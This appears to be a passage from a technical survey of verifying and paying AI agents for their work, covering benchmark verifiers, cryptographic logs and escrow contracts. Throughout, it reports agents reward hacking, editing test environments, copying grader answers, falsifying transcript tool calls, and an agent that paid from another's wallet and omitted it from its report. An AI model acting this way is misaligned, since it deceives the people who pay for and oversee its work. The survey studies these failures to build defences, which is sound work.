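Yuxuan Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. That label is debatable, since the agent did write faster code and few users would need a matrix that mixes such large and small numbers. But the task set no limit on the entries, and the agent delivered the shortcut even though its own stress test had reported a failure on a two-by-two matrix. The verifier was right to reject the code under the stated condition. But the benchmark's grades decided which choices earned credit, so a correct rejection like this could lower the verifier's score.

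### When the check relies on the agent's own work

The verifier missed six of the 36 decisive tasks. In two, it passed a failed run because it had taken the expected result from something the agent produced. In one of these, a database-recovery task, the verifier compared the delivered contents with the database the agent had repaired, so the match between them did not show that the recovery was correct. Inspecting the final state helps only if the expected result comes from a source independent of the agent's work.

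In another two tasks, the verifier rejected the only good run because it read one clause too literally. For example, it rejected a correct video-processing program that imported `sys`, a basic part of Python, because the task named only three other libraries. In the last two tasks, the verifier couldn't run the decisive checks. For one of these tasks, checking the result required an image-segmentation model that wouldn't run in the verifier's sandbox.

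A stronger model corrected some errors on selected tasks but made the same mistakes about the repaired database and the import. The method is also slow, taking tens of minutes to verify a run that took about three minutes to produce.

The researchers also let a working agent submit claims to the verifier and receive counterexamples before it finished. With the verifier, the agent solved 11 of 12 public problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, compared with 8 without it. It also solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. Each version attempted each task once, and the version with the verifier took about ten times as long. The agent without the verifier might also have solved more tasks with comparable extra computation.

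### What does an abstention cost?

Agent-as-a-Verifier can leave a result unverified, but it had to rank the runs anyway in the best-of-five test. *VeriCUA* measures how often its verifier reaches a verdict. Qiushi Sun and colleagues tested the verifier on finished runs in AndroidWorld (a phone), OSWorld (a desktop computer) and ScienceBoard (scientific software).

VeriCUA first checks which applications, folders and databases are present, then lists the requirements. For each one, it can inspect the screen or read stored data, but it can't change anything. It marks a requirement as met after one confirmation from stored data, but as unmet only after two separate checks agree. If it can't decide, it abstains.

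The researchers compared it with a visual judge and with a script that a model wrote for each task. In the table, abstentions count as rejections.

| Environment | Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Visual judge | 15.4% | 30.3% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 16.9% | 15.2% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% | 82% |
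| OSWorld | Visual judge | 27.9% | 25.0% | 100% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 25.9% | 21.9% | 100% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Visual judge | 24.8% | 40.0% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 21.7% | 27.5% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 40.0% | 70% |

The visual judge is a weak baseline because it was given only the task and the final screenshot and answered in one word. Its 27.9% on OSWorld isn't typical of judges given the whole run.

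The comparison with the generated script is more informative because the script could also read the machine's data. Even so, its false acceptance rate was close to the visual judge's in all three environments. The model that wrote the script had not inspected the applications in the same way, so the script sometimes looked for data in the wrong place.

Stored data let VeriCUA decide many more runs once it could locate that data. In AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of runs when it could inspect only the screen and 82% when it could also inspect stored data. In both cases, it wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failed runs. In one run, an agent that had to record one video recorded three. The other two verifiers accepted the run, but VeriCUA counted the new files and rejected it.

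Qiushi Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false acceptances on OSWorld were successful runs that the official checker had wrongly marked as failures. If so, VeriCUA's false acceptance rate there is closer to 5% or 6%. The visual judge's rate might also fall after a similar correction.

The published rates also allow a rough estimate of how the runs VeriCUA left undecided turned out. The official checker counted about 160 of the 361 OSWorld runs as successes. VeriCUA abstained on about 79 of the 361, including about 42 of the successes, and wrongly rejected only about four successes. The effect of abstaining therefore depends on what the principal does with the undecided runs.

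| Treatment of the 79 undecided runs | Failed runs rewarded, of 201 | Good runs not rewarded, of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject them | 28 | 46 |
| Accept them | 65 | 4 |
| Have a person decide, without errors | 28 | 4 |
| No abstentions: the visual judge decides every run | 56 | 40 |

Accepting the undecided runs would give VeriCUA a higher false acceptance rate than the visual judge. Rejecting them would leave more than a quarter of the good work unpaid. Sending them to a human reviewer would avoid both problems, but the principal would have to pay for a review of about one run in five.

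In the running example, t − f must be at least 0.35 to deter false claims when the principal checks every claim and requires no bond. On OSWorld, t − f is 0.47 with the visual judge and 0.57 with VeriCUA. VeriCUA deters false claims better, but an honest agent's average profit falls from 3.5 to about 3.1 if the principal doesn't pay for undecided runs.

A developer can instead drop the undecided runs from training, which removes about 22% of the data. Those runs may come mostly from tasks that are hard to check, so the model would get less practice at them. And if an agent is penalized less for an undecided claim than for a rejected one, an agent that hasn't done the work benefits from leaving the result where the verifier can't find it.

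### Writing the verifier before the work exists

Agent-as-a-Verifier and VeriCUA investigate each run after it ends. *Veritas* instead generates one checking program for each task in advance, which could save work for a developer who wants to score thousands of attempts at the same task. A coding agent writes the program from the task and the initial environment, without seeing a correct solution or any attempts. The program then passes or fails each attempt.

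The agent has no labelled attempts to test its program on. *Veritas* gives it a list of the evidence the program will receive, a searchable library of professional rules that tasks often leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checks. One rule is that when the log and the final state are both relevant to a requirement, the program should go by the final state. In one customer-service case, the conversation contained a date of birth, but the database had no record of an identity check. An ordinary coding agent's program accepted the run because of the date of birth, while the program from *Veritas* rejected it.

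On τ²-bench, *Veritas* reached a kappa of 0.79 against the official verdicts, while seven ordinary coding agents using the same model ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. These figures count a missing verdict as an error. Without the nine principles, *Veritas* fell to 0.25, below the 0.56 scored by the coding agent it is built on. The extra information had led it to write more checks, which rejected more correct work.

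Even with the principles, the programs were still too strict. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, the correct answers that come with the benchmark. An honest agent would lose its reward more often than not under such a verifier. Most of the attempts in the experiment were artificial, such as a correct solution with one part removed, so the programs may perform differently on real agents' work.

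### Flaws in the official tests

Official tests more often make the opposite mistake and accept work that is wrong. *Veritas* looked for wrong verdicts by running the tests on attempts already known to be correct or incorrect. On 33 of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, the test accepted at least one attempt that was nearly right but still wrong. On another 24, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. On 23 of those, the test checks nothing else, so that agent gets full marks.

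All 24 are airline tasks. Advani used τ²-bench's final-state comparison to find failed airline runs, so his count of false successes there may be too low.

In the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the tests for 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks to the reference solution after the researchers removed one block of its changes. Terminal-Bench 4.0 had a lower rate, with confirmed defects in 6 of 66 tasks, but the researchers used less sharply targeted attempts there, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

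Expert review doesn't remove all such flaws. SWE-bench tests agents on repairing real software. *Veritas* recounts that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI in 2024 and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. A year later, other researchers found that the tests for 26 of those 500 still accepted wrong repairs.

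In February 2026, OpenAI published another audit, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer had value as a measure of coding ability.

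A test with the right conditions can still give the wrong result if the agent can interfere with it. *Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, its successor SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The official verifiers had run their tests in an environment that the agent's work could modify, and accepted the output. A verifier should therefore copy the result into a clean environment and run its own tests there.

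### How often do agents exploit a check?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how often 13 models from 2024 and 2025 used exploits on data-processing and programming tasks they could have completed honestly. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks, it rose to 1.8% for Sonnet, 1.2% for Opus, and 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A developer who tests a verifier only on easy tasks may therefore underestimate how often agents will exploit it.

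Across all models and tasks, stricter checks and less access to the grader's files reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that agents completed barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). The classifier that found the exploits recognises known patterns, so it may have missed new ones.

CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, found lower rates when it reviewed logs from its own evaluations in late 2025. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed five by satisfying the tests without really fixing the code, and o3 passed two by looking up later versions of the code. On the security benchmark Cybench, CAISI found that GPT-5 had used a published solution in three cases and o3 in one. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks but that attempts were much more common. It checked the successful cases by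 hand, but its search tool could have missed others.

CAISI's rates count only cheating that earned a pass, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* counts any run with an exploit, whether or not the final answer was correct.

Developers often keep some tests hidden so that agents can't tailor their work to them. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, tested this safeguard on programming problems where cheating was easy. They observed explicit reward hacking by both Codex and Claude Code. An LLM judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. This suggests that reading the agent's code can reveal cheating that another test would miss.

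### What the final state leaves out

Even a perfect check of the result can't show how the agent achieved it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* scores correctness and exploits separately because a run can include both a correct answer and an exploit. Its grader recomputes the answers outside the agent's sandbox, but an answer that the agent copied from the grader's files is still correct. Among the 13 models, o3 had both the second-highest success rate (87.9%) and the second-highest exploit rate (11.8%).

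Some verifiers deliberately ignore the agent's methods. VeriCUA's instructions for recorded runs tell the model to list only requirements about the final state, on the grounds that the method doesn't matter if that state is right. This is sensible when several methods are acceptable, such as changing a setting through a menu or a command, but it is a mistake when the principal cares which one the agent chose.

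In June 2026, an OpenAI agent paid fees on a test network, a practice version of a blockchain, from someone else's wallet. It left the payment out of its final report, and the incident became public only that autumn. Checking the work the agent was supposed to deliver might not reveal such a payment, because the funds are missing from another person's wallet. That wallet's balance is also part of the final state, but a verifier would have to know to check it. A principal listing things to protect can include the customer's music plan, but not everything that belongs to everyone else.

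The log would show which wallet the agent used. A principal could therefore add a condition such as "the agent paid only from the wallet it was given" and require the verifier to check the log. This helps only if the agent couldn't delete or alter the log. Agent-as-a-Verifier allows such conditions, but a person or model has to include them among the acceptance conditions. Otherwise, the run can still be "verified" when the agent's account includes a false step, because that step doesn't affect the verdict on the final result.

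## What can signed records and cryptographic proofs establish?

A log can show which wallet an agent paid from, but the principal first needs to know that the log is genuine. Cryptography can help with this, but it can also create false confidence, because a record may be authentic and unaltered even though the agent never did the task. The table separates four things a verifier may want to know.

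| Property | What can establish it | On the subscription task |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the record | A digital signature, TLSNotary | The merchant's server sent the "cancelled" page |
| Whether anyone changed it | A hash, a digital signature, a Merkle root | The log is the same as when the harness recorded it |
| Which program ran | Trusted hardware, a zero-knowledge proof | The operator ran the version of the agent that the customer approved |
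| Whether the agent did the task | Inspection of the account, or a formal proof based on accurate records | The video plan is inactive and the music plan is still active |

If an agent writes "both plans are in order" and signs the statement, a verifier can be sure who wrote it and that nobody has edited it. The statement may still be false, for example if the music plan is gone.

### Hashes, signatures and Merkle roots

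A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A verifier that received a log's hash yesterday can recompute the hash today and compare the two to see whether the log has changed.

Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't identify the author. A digital signature does, as long as only the author holds the secret key. But old signatures stay valid, so an agent could submit a merchant's genuine confirmation of last year's cancellation as proof of a new one. To prevent this, the merchant has to include the date and the account number in the signed message.

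An operator may want to show a verifier one log entry without handing over the rest. A Merkle root makes this possible by combining the hashes of all the entries in pairs until only one hash remains. With a hash function H and four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the steps are

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

If the verifier has the root, the operator can prove that the third entry belongs to the log by supplying that entry, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the one it already has. For a log of a million entries, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes.

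The root protects the entries only after somebody publishes it. It can't show that an entry was false from the start or that an action was never logged.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified tool calls in their own transcripts, although the investigation by METR (2026) and a contractor from Redwood Research found only small-scale cases. Hashing or signing such a transcript afterwards would only preserve the falsification.

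The record must come from software that the agent can't alter. A harness can run on a separate machine, pass the agent's requests to the tools, and record what it sent and what came back. It should keep its signing key on that machine, since an agent that can use the key can sign anything. If the harness also sends each new hash of the log to a third party immediately, nobody can rewrite the log later without creating a mismatch with the third party's copy.

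These measures protect the principal from the agent, but not from an operator who controls the harness and benefits when a claim is accepted. A customer who hires another company's agent needs evidence that neither the agent nor the company can alter.

### Proving what a web server sent

An ordinary visit to a website leaves no cryptographic proof of what the page said. Under TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, the browser and the server share secret keys for the session. The agent's software therefore has the same key that the server used to authenticate the page, so it could fabricate a different page afterwards.

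TLSNotary prevents this by splitting the browser's share of the secrets between the agent and a notary, a separate program that takes part in the connection without seeing the page. Neither can fabricate the server's reply alone. The notary then signs a code that fixes the contents of the session, and the agent can later reveal all or part of them. This requires nothing from the merchant, but the verifier has to trust that the notary and the agent didn't collude.

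For the subscription, the agent could prove that the merchant's server sent a page with the video plan marked "cancelled". This is much better evidence than a screenshot, which the agent could have edited. But it shows only what the server sent at that moment, so it doesn't rule out a later change such as the free month. The agent can also still hide the line for the music plan. The page may also be wrong, for example if the merchant's website shows a cancellation that its billing system never stored.

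A principal can close some of these gaps by requiring proof of the full account page, including the account number, from a session that starts after the agent's last change.

### Proving which program ran

Trusted hardware is a processor with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that shields a program from the machine's owner. The processor hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in, which produces a signed statement called an attestation. A verifier compares the hash with that of the program it expected. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could let an attacker forge attestations.

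An attestation could show the customer that the operator ran the approved agent rather than a cheaper one. It wouldn't show what the agent did to her account, because the same program may cancel the right plan on one run and both plans on the next. Attestation is more useful for a short program with predictable behaviour, such as one that opens the account after the agent stops, reads the two lines and reports them. People can review such a program in advance, and the attestation then shows that the operator didn't replace it.

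A zero-knowledge proof of computation can establish something similar without relying on a chip manufacturer. It shows that a stated program produced a stated output from some input, and the prover can keep the input secret. If the merchant published a Merkle root of its customer records every night, it could prove that one customer's record reads "video cancelled, music active" without revealing anyone else's. The proof would show that the lookup was correct, but the records themselves could still be wrong.

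Such proofs are quick to check, but producing one takes far more computation than running the program. They therefore suit a short calculation like this lookup much better than an hour's work by a large language model.

### TessPay: payment on proof of execution

Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, combine several of these methods in a payment system for agents. A task goes through six steps:

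1. The customer's own agent turns her request into three documents, called mandates, which record what she wants, which services she will buy at what price, and what payment she authorises. TessPay stores hashes of them on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.
2. An authorisation service issues a digital pass that limits what the agents may do. The pass includes a hash of the agent's standing instructions and tool settings, which ties it to one version of the agent.
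3. An escrow program locks the money, and a coordinating agent delegates the task to a service agent.
4. While the service agent works, TLSNotary produces receipts for the delegation, the calls to the language model and the calls to outside tools.
5. A group of validators checks the receipts. TessPay combines them with the pass and any hardware attestation into a Proof of Task Execution, and puts its Merkle root on the blockchain.
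6. The coordinating agent submits the root to the escrow program, which checks it and pays the service agent. If verification fails or time runs out, the customer gets a refund.

The validators use a Byzantine fault-tolerant method, so they can still agree correctly if fewer than a third of them are faulty or dishonest. With ten validators, three could take bribes without changing the outcome. But all ten examine the same receipts, so their agreement doesn't help when the receipts leave something out.

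Another program, the agent contract, lists the proof required for each kind of task, such as an order receipt for a purchase. If the contract for the subscription task required proof only about the video plan, an agent that had cancelled both plans could collect the money with genuine receipts, and the validators would be following their rules correctly by accepting them.

Goenka and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They suggest that future work use probabilistic models to compare the output with the customer's request, because pass-or-fail proofs might miss lazy or invented work. If those models work like the LLM judges in other systems, they will have similar error rates.

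TessPay requires stronger evidence for larger payments. Below $10, it relies mainly on the digital pass and may replace TLSNotary with a simpler receipt check. Payments from $10 to $1,000 require the full TLSNotary evidence. Above $1,000, TessPay also requires several notaries or a hardware attestation, and may add a period for challenging the payment. This saves effort on small tasks, but an operator with thousands of $5 tasks could profit from false claims that are each too small to trigger a full check.

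Goenka and colleagues also rely on trusted hardware to defend against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, redirects it. An attestation is weak protection against this because the malicious text is an input, so the approved program still runs and its hash stays the same. They list injection attacks that get past fixed checksums as future work.

*TessPay*'s security analysis considers four attacks: a fake deposit, a payout without proof, a break-in to the control system, and the reuse of a signature from a test network. None of these involves an agent that submits genuine receipts for bad work. The analysis of a break-in concentrates on stolen keys, which TessPay stores outside the control system. But the part that holds the keys pays out on the control system's instruction, so an intruder who could get a false proof accepted might not need to steal the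 keys. *TessPay* reports no measurements of speed, cost or wrong verdicts, so the design is untested.

*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) applies the same approach to what agents claim they can do. It describes a registry that gives each agent a permanent identifier and links it to an owner. An agent's listing must define each ability precisely, including its input and output formats, limits and typical subtasks. TessIndex runs a matching test for each ability in trusted hardware. Descriptions stay on central servers, while hashes and test results go on a blockchain, where the consensus of many computers protects them from later changes.

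That consensus makes a test result hard to alter, but it doesn't ensure that the test is good. Passing also shows only that the agent succeeded earlier, so an agent that passed a cancellation test last month can still cancel the wrong plan today. TessIndex also lists each agent's average success rate, which is only as reliable as the verdicts used to calculate it.

### Contracts that require a proof for every action

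TessPay collects evidence about what an agent has already done. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to prove, before each action, that the action can't break the agreement. To collect its payment, the agent must then prove that the goal has been met. A proof here is a mathematical argument in a formal language, and a small program can check every step. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the other party can check it easily and doesn't have to trust the agent.

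The parties first agree on a goal, usually a deadline, and clauses that must hold throughout the task. A program called the Airlock holds the payment in escrow and runs the agent in a sandbox, where the agent can affect the outside world only through the Airlock's tools. For each tool call, the Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove, and makes the call only if the checker accepts the proof. Both parties can use hardware attestation to confirm which version of the Airlock is running.

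In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. Spending must stay within €2,000, each hotel needs a rating of at least 7, and only the consulate may receive the passport. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The hotel then gets a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded 5. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. It blocks these actions because the agent can't prove that they respect the clauses, not because it has detected the commission or the trick. When the agent asks for its €300 fee before the visa arrives, it can't prove that the goal has been met, so it gets the money only once the family has its bookings and visa.

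The requirement for a single call looks like this. Let s be the state of the things the contract keeps track of, and let C(s) mean that all the clauses hold in s. Each tool comes with a model D, and D(s, s′) means that a call starting from s might lead to s′. The agent must prove that

for every s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies C(s), and every s′ with D(s, s′), C(s′) holds

This covers the states during a call as well as the one at the end. The model must also allow at least one outcome, since otherwise the agent could "prove" anything about a call that the model doesn't cover. The state may change during the search for a proof, so the proof must also cover a limited number of the Airlock's own steps in that time.

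For the subscription, s could contain the status of the two plans, and the clause could require the music plan to stay active. According to its model, the "cancel video plan" tool changes only the video plan, so the proof is trivial. The model of the "cancel everything" tool includes a state with the music plan cancelled, so no proof exists and the agent can't use that tool.

To get paid, the agent must prove that the goal holds in every state that fits what it can see, so it has to look up the video plan's status first. Once a proof is accepted, the Airlock releases the money without the customer's approval, so she can't withhold payment for finished work. If the deadline passes before a proof is accepted, she gets a refund.

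### What the customer still has to trust

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that these guarantees hold for any agent, including a malicious one, under assumptions about everything around the agent.

| Assumption | How it could fail on the subscription task |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The Airlock works as designed, including when it starts and ends the contract | It releases the payment before the checker has finished |
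| The agent can't act outside the Airlock | The agent finds the customer's password and logs in directly |
| The models include everything that can happen during a call | Cancelling the video plan also cancels the music plan |
| The records match the world | The merchant reports a cancellation but continues to charge for the plan |
| The clauses and the goal express what the customer wants | The contract doesn't require the cancellation to take effect before the next payment |

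Experts can inspect the checker and the Airlock once and reuse the result for many contracts. The descriptions of what each tool does are harder to secure, because they depend on services that other companies run and may change without notice. If the merchant starts selling the two plans as a bundle, the old description of "cancel video plan" becomes false. The agent's proof would still pass, and the Airlock would allow a call that cancels both plans.

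A model can be too cautious. If it allows for the merchant cancelling the music plan by mistake at any moment, the agent can never prove that the plan will stay active, and the Airlock will block every call. The customer could accept a weaker clause, which says only that the agent never requests a change to the music plan. The agent can prove that, but the customer would then bear the risk of the merchant's mistakes.

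Spending limits are easier to guarantee because the Airlock can record a payment before making it. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, it enters each payment's maximum in a ledger before asking the payment provider to authorise the payment. With a budget of €2,000 and €900 already entered, the agent can commit at most €1,100 more. If the Airlock recorded payments only when the charges arrived, the agent could get two payments of €1,100 authorised before either appeared in the ledger. The guarantee still depends on the provider never charging more than the authorised maximum.

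The wording of the goal matters too. Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish between a record that a hotel confirmed a booking and the claim that it still holds the room. Authentication shows where a report came from, not that it is true. The record remains accurate even if the hotel cancels the next day, but the claim that it still holds the room also requires the hotel to keep its promise until the confirmation expires. Similarly, "the merchant confirmed the cancellation" remains true after the agent accepts the free month, so if that is the goal, the agent gets paid even though the plan is active again. The customer should make the goal depend on the plan's status when the Airlock pays.

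### Which tasks can have a formal goal?

A formal goal works well when the result consists of amounts, dates, recipients or recorded statuses, as in the travel and subscription tasks. It can also work for some programming tasks, at least in principle. Tests missed the faulty two-by-two eigenvalue shortcut because they covered only some matrices. If the goal had required correct answers for every permitted matrix, the agent could not have proved that the shortcut met it. But someone would have to state that requirement exactly, and a proof about a computer's rounding errors can be very hard to find even when the code is good.

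Only part of the goal of the file reviews in OverclaimBench could be stated formally. An agent could prove from the Airlock's records that its tools returned every line of every file. Such a proof would prevent false claims of a complete reading, but an agent can still miss defects in lines it has read.

For judgements that can't be expressed as a formula, such as whether a hotel suits a family, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert", either a person or a language model with a fixed prompt. The contract treats the expert's verdict as true. The Airlock records the verdict, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. The expert can still be wrong, and a hotel could write its description to win a high rating. A proof that relies on the verdict is therefore no more reliable than the expert.

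The contract may also be wrong. One that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would pay for a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having an AI system draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for absurd outcomes the clauses would allow, but they haven't tested how well this works.

They have written the framework's definitions and proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but leave a practical evaluation to future work. Nobody yet knows how often agents would find the proofs they need before time runs out. An agent that does the task but can't prove it is falsely rejected and goes unpaid. In the running example, where the pay is 10 and the work costs 4, an honest agent would profit only if it found the proof more than 40% of the time. If searching for proofs added 2 to its costs, it would need to succeed more than 60% of the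 time.

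## Who decides whether an agent gets paid?

Most systems for paying agents don't require a formal proof. Either someone approves the work, or the payment goes through without approval. The systems differ in who decides and in what happens if nobody does.

| Arrangement | Who judges the work | What happens without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment for each request | Nobody | The seller already has the money |
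| Escrow with an evaluator | One evaluator, whom the customer names | The customer can get a refund after a deadline |
| Escrow with underwriting | An evaluator, while an underwriter covers some losses | The signed agreement sets the deadlines |
| Billing per resolved conversation | Often the seller's own software | The seller may count the customer's silence as success |

### Paying without a judgement

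x402 is a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. Its name comes from 402, the code with which a web server can tell a visitor that payment is required. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, describe the usual sequence. An agent requests a page or service, and the server replies with its price and terms. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The server, or a go-between called a facilitator, then verifies and settles the payment, and the server returns the result.

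The signature shows that the payer authorised the payment, but nobody checks whether the result is any good. That is reasonable for a one-cent weather report, since an unhappy customer can stop buying. But if the customer with two subscriptions paid an agent 10 this way, she could receive only the word "done" and have no way within x402 to get her money back.

Even when nobody has to judge the quality of the work, either the payer or the service has to go first. In *SoK*, an October survey of payment systems for agents, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the official x402 software with a service that computes hashes of documents. By default, the service did the work before the payment was final, so it went unpaid in both tests where the researchers made the payment fail at the last moment. Payment in advance prevented this, but agents then paid and got no result in both tests where the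 service failed. The researchers also redirected a payment from one document to another at the same price, which they could prevent by having the payer sign the request along with the payment.

### One evaluator and a deadline

With escrow, the customer doesn't have to pay the agent before the work is done, and the agent doesn't have to start before the money is set aside. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard escrow program for Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. The program holds the customer's money until an evaluator has assessed the result. It closely resembles the Agent Commerce Protocol from Virtuals, the company where Lim works, which also holds payment until an evaluator's assessment. The proposal came out in February 2026 and is still marked as a draft, so its rules may change.

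Under the draft, a job goes through these steps:

1. The client creates a job with a description, a deadline and the account address of an evaluator.
2. The client and the provider, meaning the agent or its operator, settle on a price, and the client locks that amount in escrow.
3. The provider does the work and submits a 32-byte reference to it.
4. The evaluator accepts the work, which releases the money to the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
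5. If the deadline passes without a verdict, anyone can trigger a refund.

A common type of hash is 32 bytes long. If the provider submits the hash of a report, the evaluator can later confirm that the report it received is the one the provider committed to. The hash doesn't show that the report is any good. It also doesn't show that the client got a copy, because the file itself stays off the blockchain. The draft also allows the provider to submit other kinds of reference instead of a hash of the work.

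A client that has locked the money can't withdraw it before the deadline unless the client is also the evaluator. This protects a provider that has started work. But if the evaluator is offline, the client can get a refund after the deadline, and a provider that submitted good work on time goes unpaid. The evaluator can still approve the work late if nobody has claimed the refund. When Rui Sun and colleagues tested 12 late verdicts, the escrow paid the provider in eight. The result may therefore depend on whether the approval or the refund claim reaches the blockchain first.

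The draft's sample code adds an incentive to approve. It lets the platform pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only if the evaluator accepts the work. With a 5% fee on a job priced at 10, the evaluator earns 0.5 for approving and nothing for rejecting.

The sample code also omits a safeguard that the draft's text requires. The escrow should refuse the client's money if the price differs from the one the client expected. Without that check, a provider could raise the price just before the client pays, if the client has authorised a large enough transfer.

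### Three kinds of bad evaluator

The draft allows the client to also be the evaluator. A dishonest client can then receive good work, reject it and take back its money. In the running example, the agent would lose the 4 it spent on the work. The draft offers no appeal, so the provider has to trust the client much as it would without an escrow.

An evaluator may instead be working with the provider. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer posting as agenttech describes how one person could act as both provider and evaluator from two accounts. That person could collect the payment without delivering anything, and the blockchain would show an ordinary completed job. This works only if the client names that evaluator, but a dishonest marketplace might recommend it. The sample code doesn't prevent the provider and the evaluator from using the same address. A check for this would be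 easy to add, but a provider could easily evade it by using a second address.

An evaluator can also be honest but careless. Rui Sun and colleagues had 14 language models evaluate 120 chatbot answers that people had already rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They counted the 48 answers rated 3 or 4 as good. The last column of the table gives the share of good answers each model approved minus the share of weak ones it approved, which is t − f in the incentive condition.

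| Evaluator | Weak answers approved, of 72 | Good answers not approved, of 48 | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 | 0.26 |

None of these four models reaches the 0.35 that the running example requires when every claim is checked and the agent posts no bond. The comparison is rough, because the helpfulness of a chat answer is a matter of degree and the researchers chose the cutoff. The tests of the Universal Verifier showed that better judges exist, but the draft does not require a client to use one.

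Some models didn't always give a usable verdict. GLM-5.3 gave none for 39 answers, in 38 cases because it reached its output limit. An escrow treats an unusable verdict as no response and refunds the client at the deadline. Reading badly formatted verdicts more leniently across all the tests turned 91 of these refunds into 67 payments and 24 explicit rejections. Forty of the 67 payments were for weak answers, because the lenient reading put the evaluators' decisions into effect without improving them.

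### Altering the evidence

Rui Sun and colleagues also tested whether altered evidence would stop a payment. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each did eight tasks that required computing the hash of one or two documents. The models computed the correct hash in all 64 attempts. Nine final answers broke the required format, but a more lenient reading recovered them.

None of the agents had cheated. The researchers then replayed the 64 answers through the *ERC-8183* escrow, once unchanged and three times with an alteration they had made themselves. They compared a designated evaluator with a program that recomputes the hash and that the provider itself can start.

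| What the researchers changed | Payments with a designated evaluator | Payments with the hash program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| The evidence of which input the task used | 64 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| The submitted hash | 64 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| The evaluator gave no verdict | 0 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

The escrow doesn't check the evidence itself, so it caught neither alteration. It released the money whenever the evaluator approved, which led to 128 wrong payments, 64 for each alteration. These don't show how often a real evaluator would miss the change, because the test had the evaluator approve. When the verdict was missing, none of the 64 honest providers got paid.

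The hash program solved both problems because its tasks have one right answer that a blockchain can recompute. For documents of about 6 to 42 kilobytes, the check used 3 to 21 times as much gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures and charges for computation, as an ordinary approval. A similar program couldn't recompute whether the music plan is still active. It would need authenticated data from the merchant, which would have the same gaps as signed records.

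### Bonds for evaluators

For most tasks, someone has to judge the work. For valuable jobs, the draft recommends reputation or staking, which means that the evaluator deposits a bond. Without a bond, a bribe only has to exceed what the evaluator expects to earn from future work, and an evaluator with a new account has almost nothing to lose.

Rui Sun and colleagues calculate how large the bonds must be when payment requires several approvals. Let G be the provider's gain from a wrongful payment, m the number of approvals needed, and q the chance that a false approval costs an evaluator its bond B. Buying the approvals is unprofitable if

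m × q × B > G

Suppose a job pays 10, two evaluators must approve it, and half of all false approvals lead to a penalty. Each evaluator's bond must then exceed 10. If only one false approval in 20 leads to a penalty, each bond must exceed 100. Evaluators, like agents, need a separate bond for each job.

Before an evaluator's bond can be taken, somebody has to discover that an approval was false and prove it, which brings back the problem the evaluator was meant to solve. For a written analysis, such proof may not exist. Penalising only wrong approvals would also encourage evaluators to reject anything doubtful, which would hurt honest providers.

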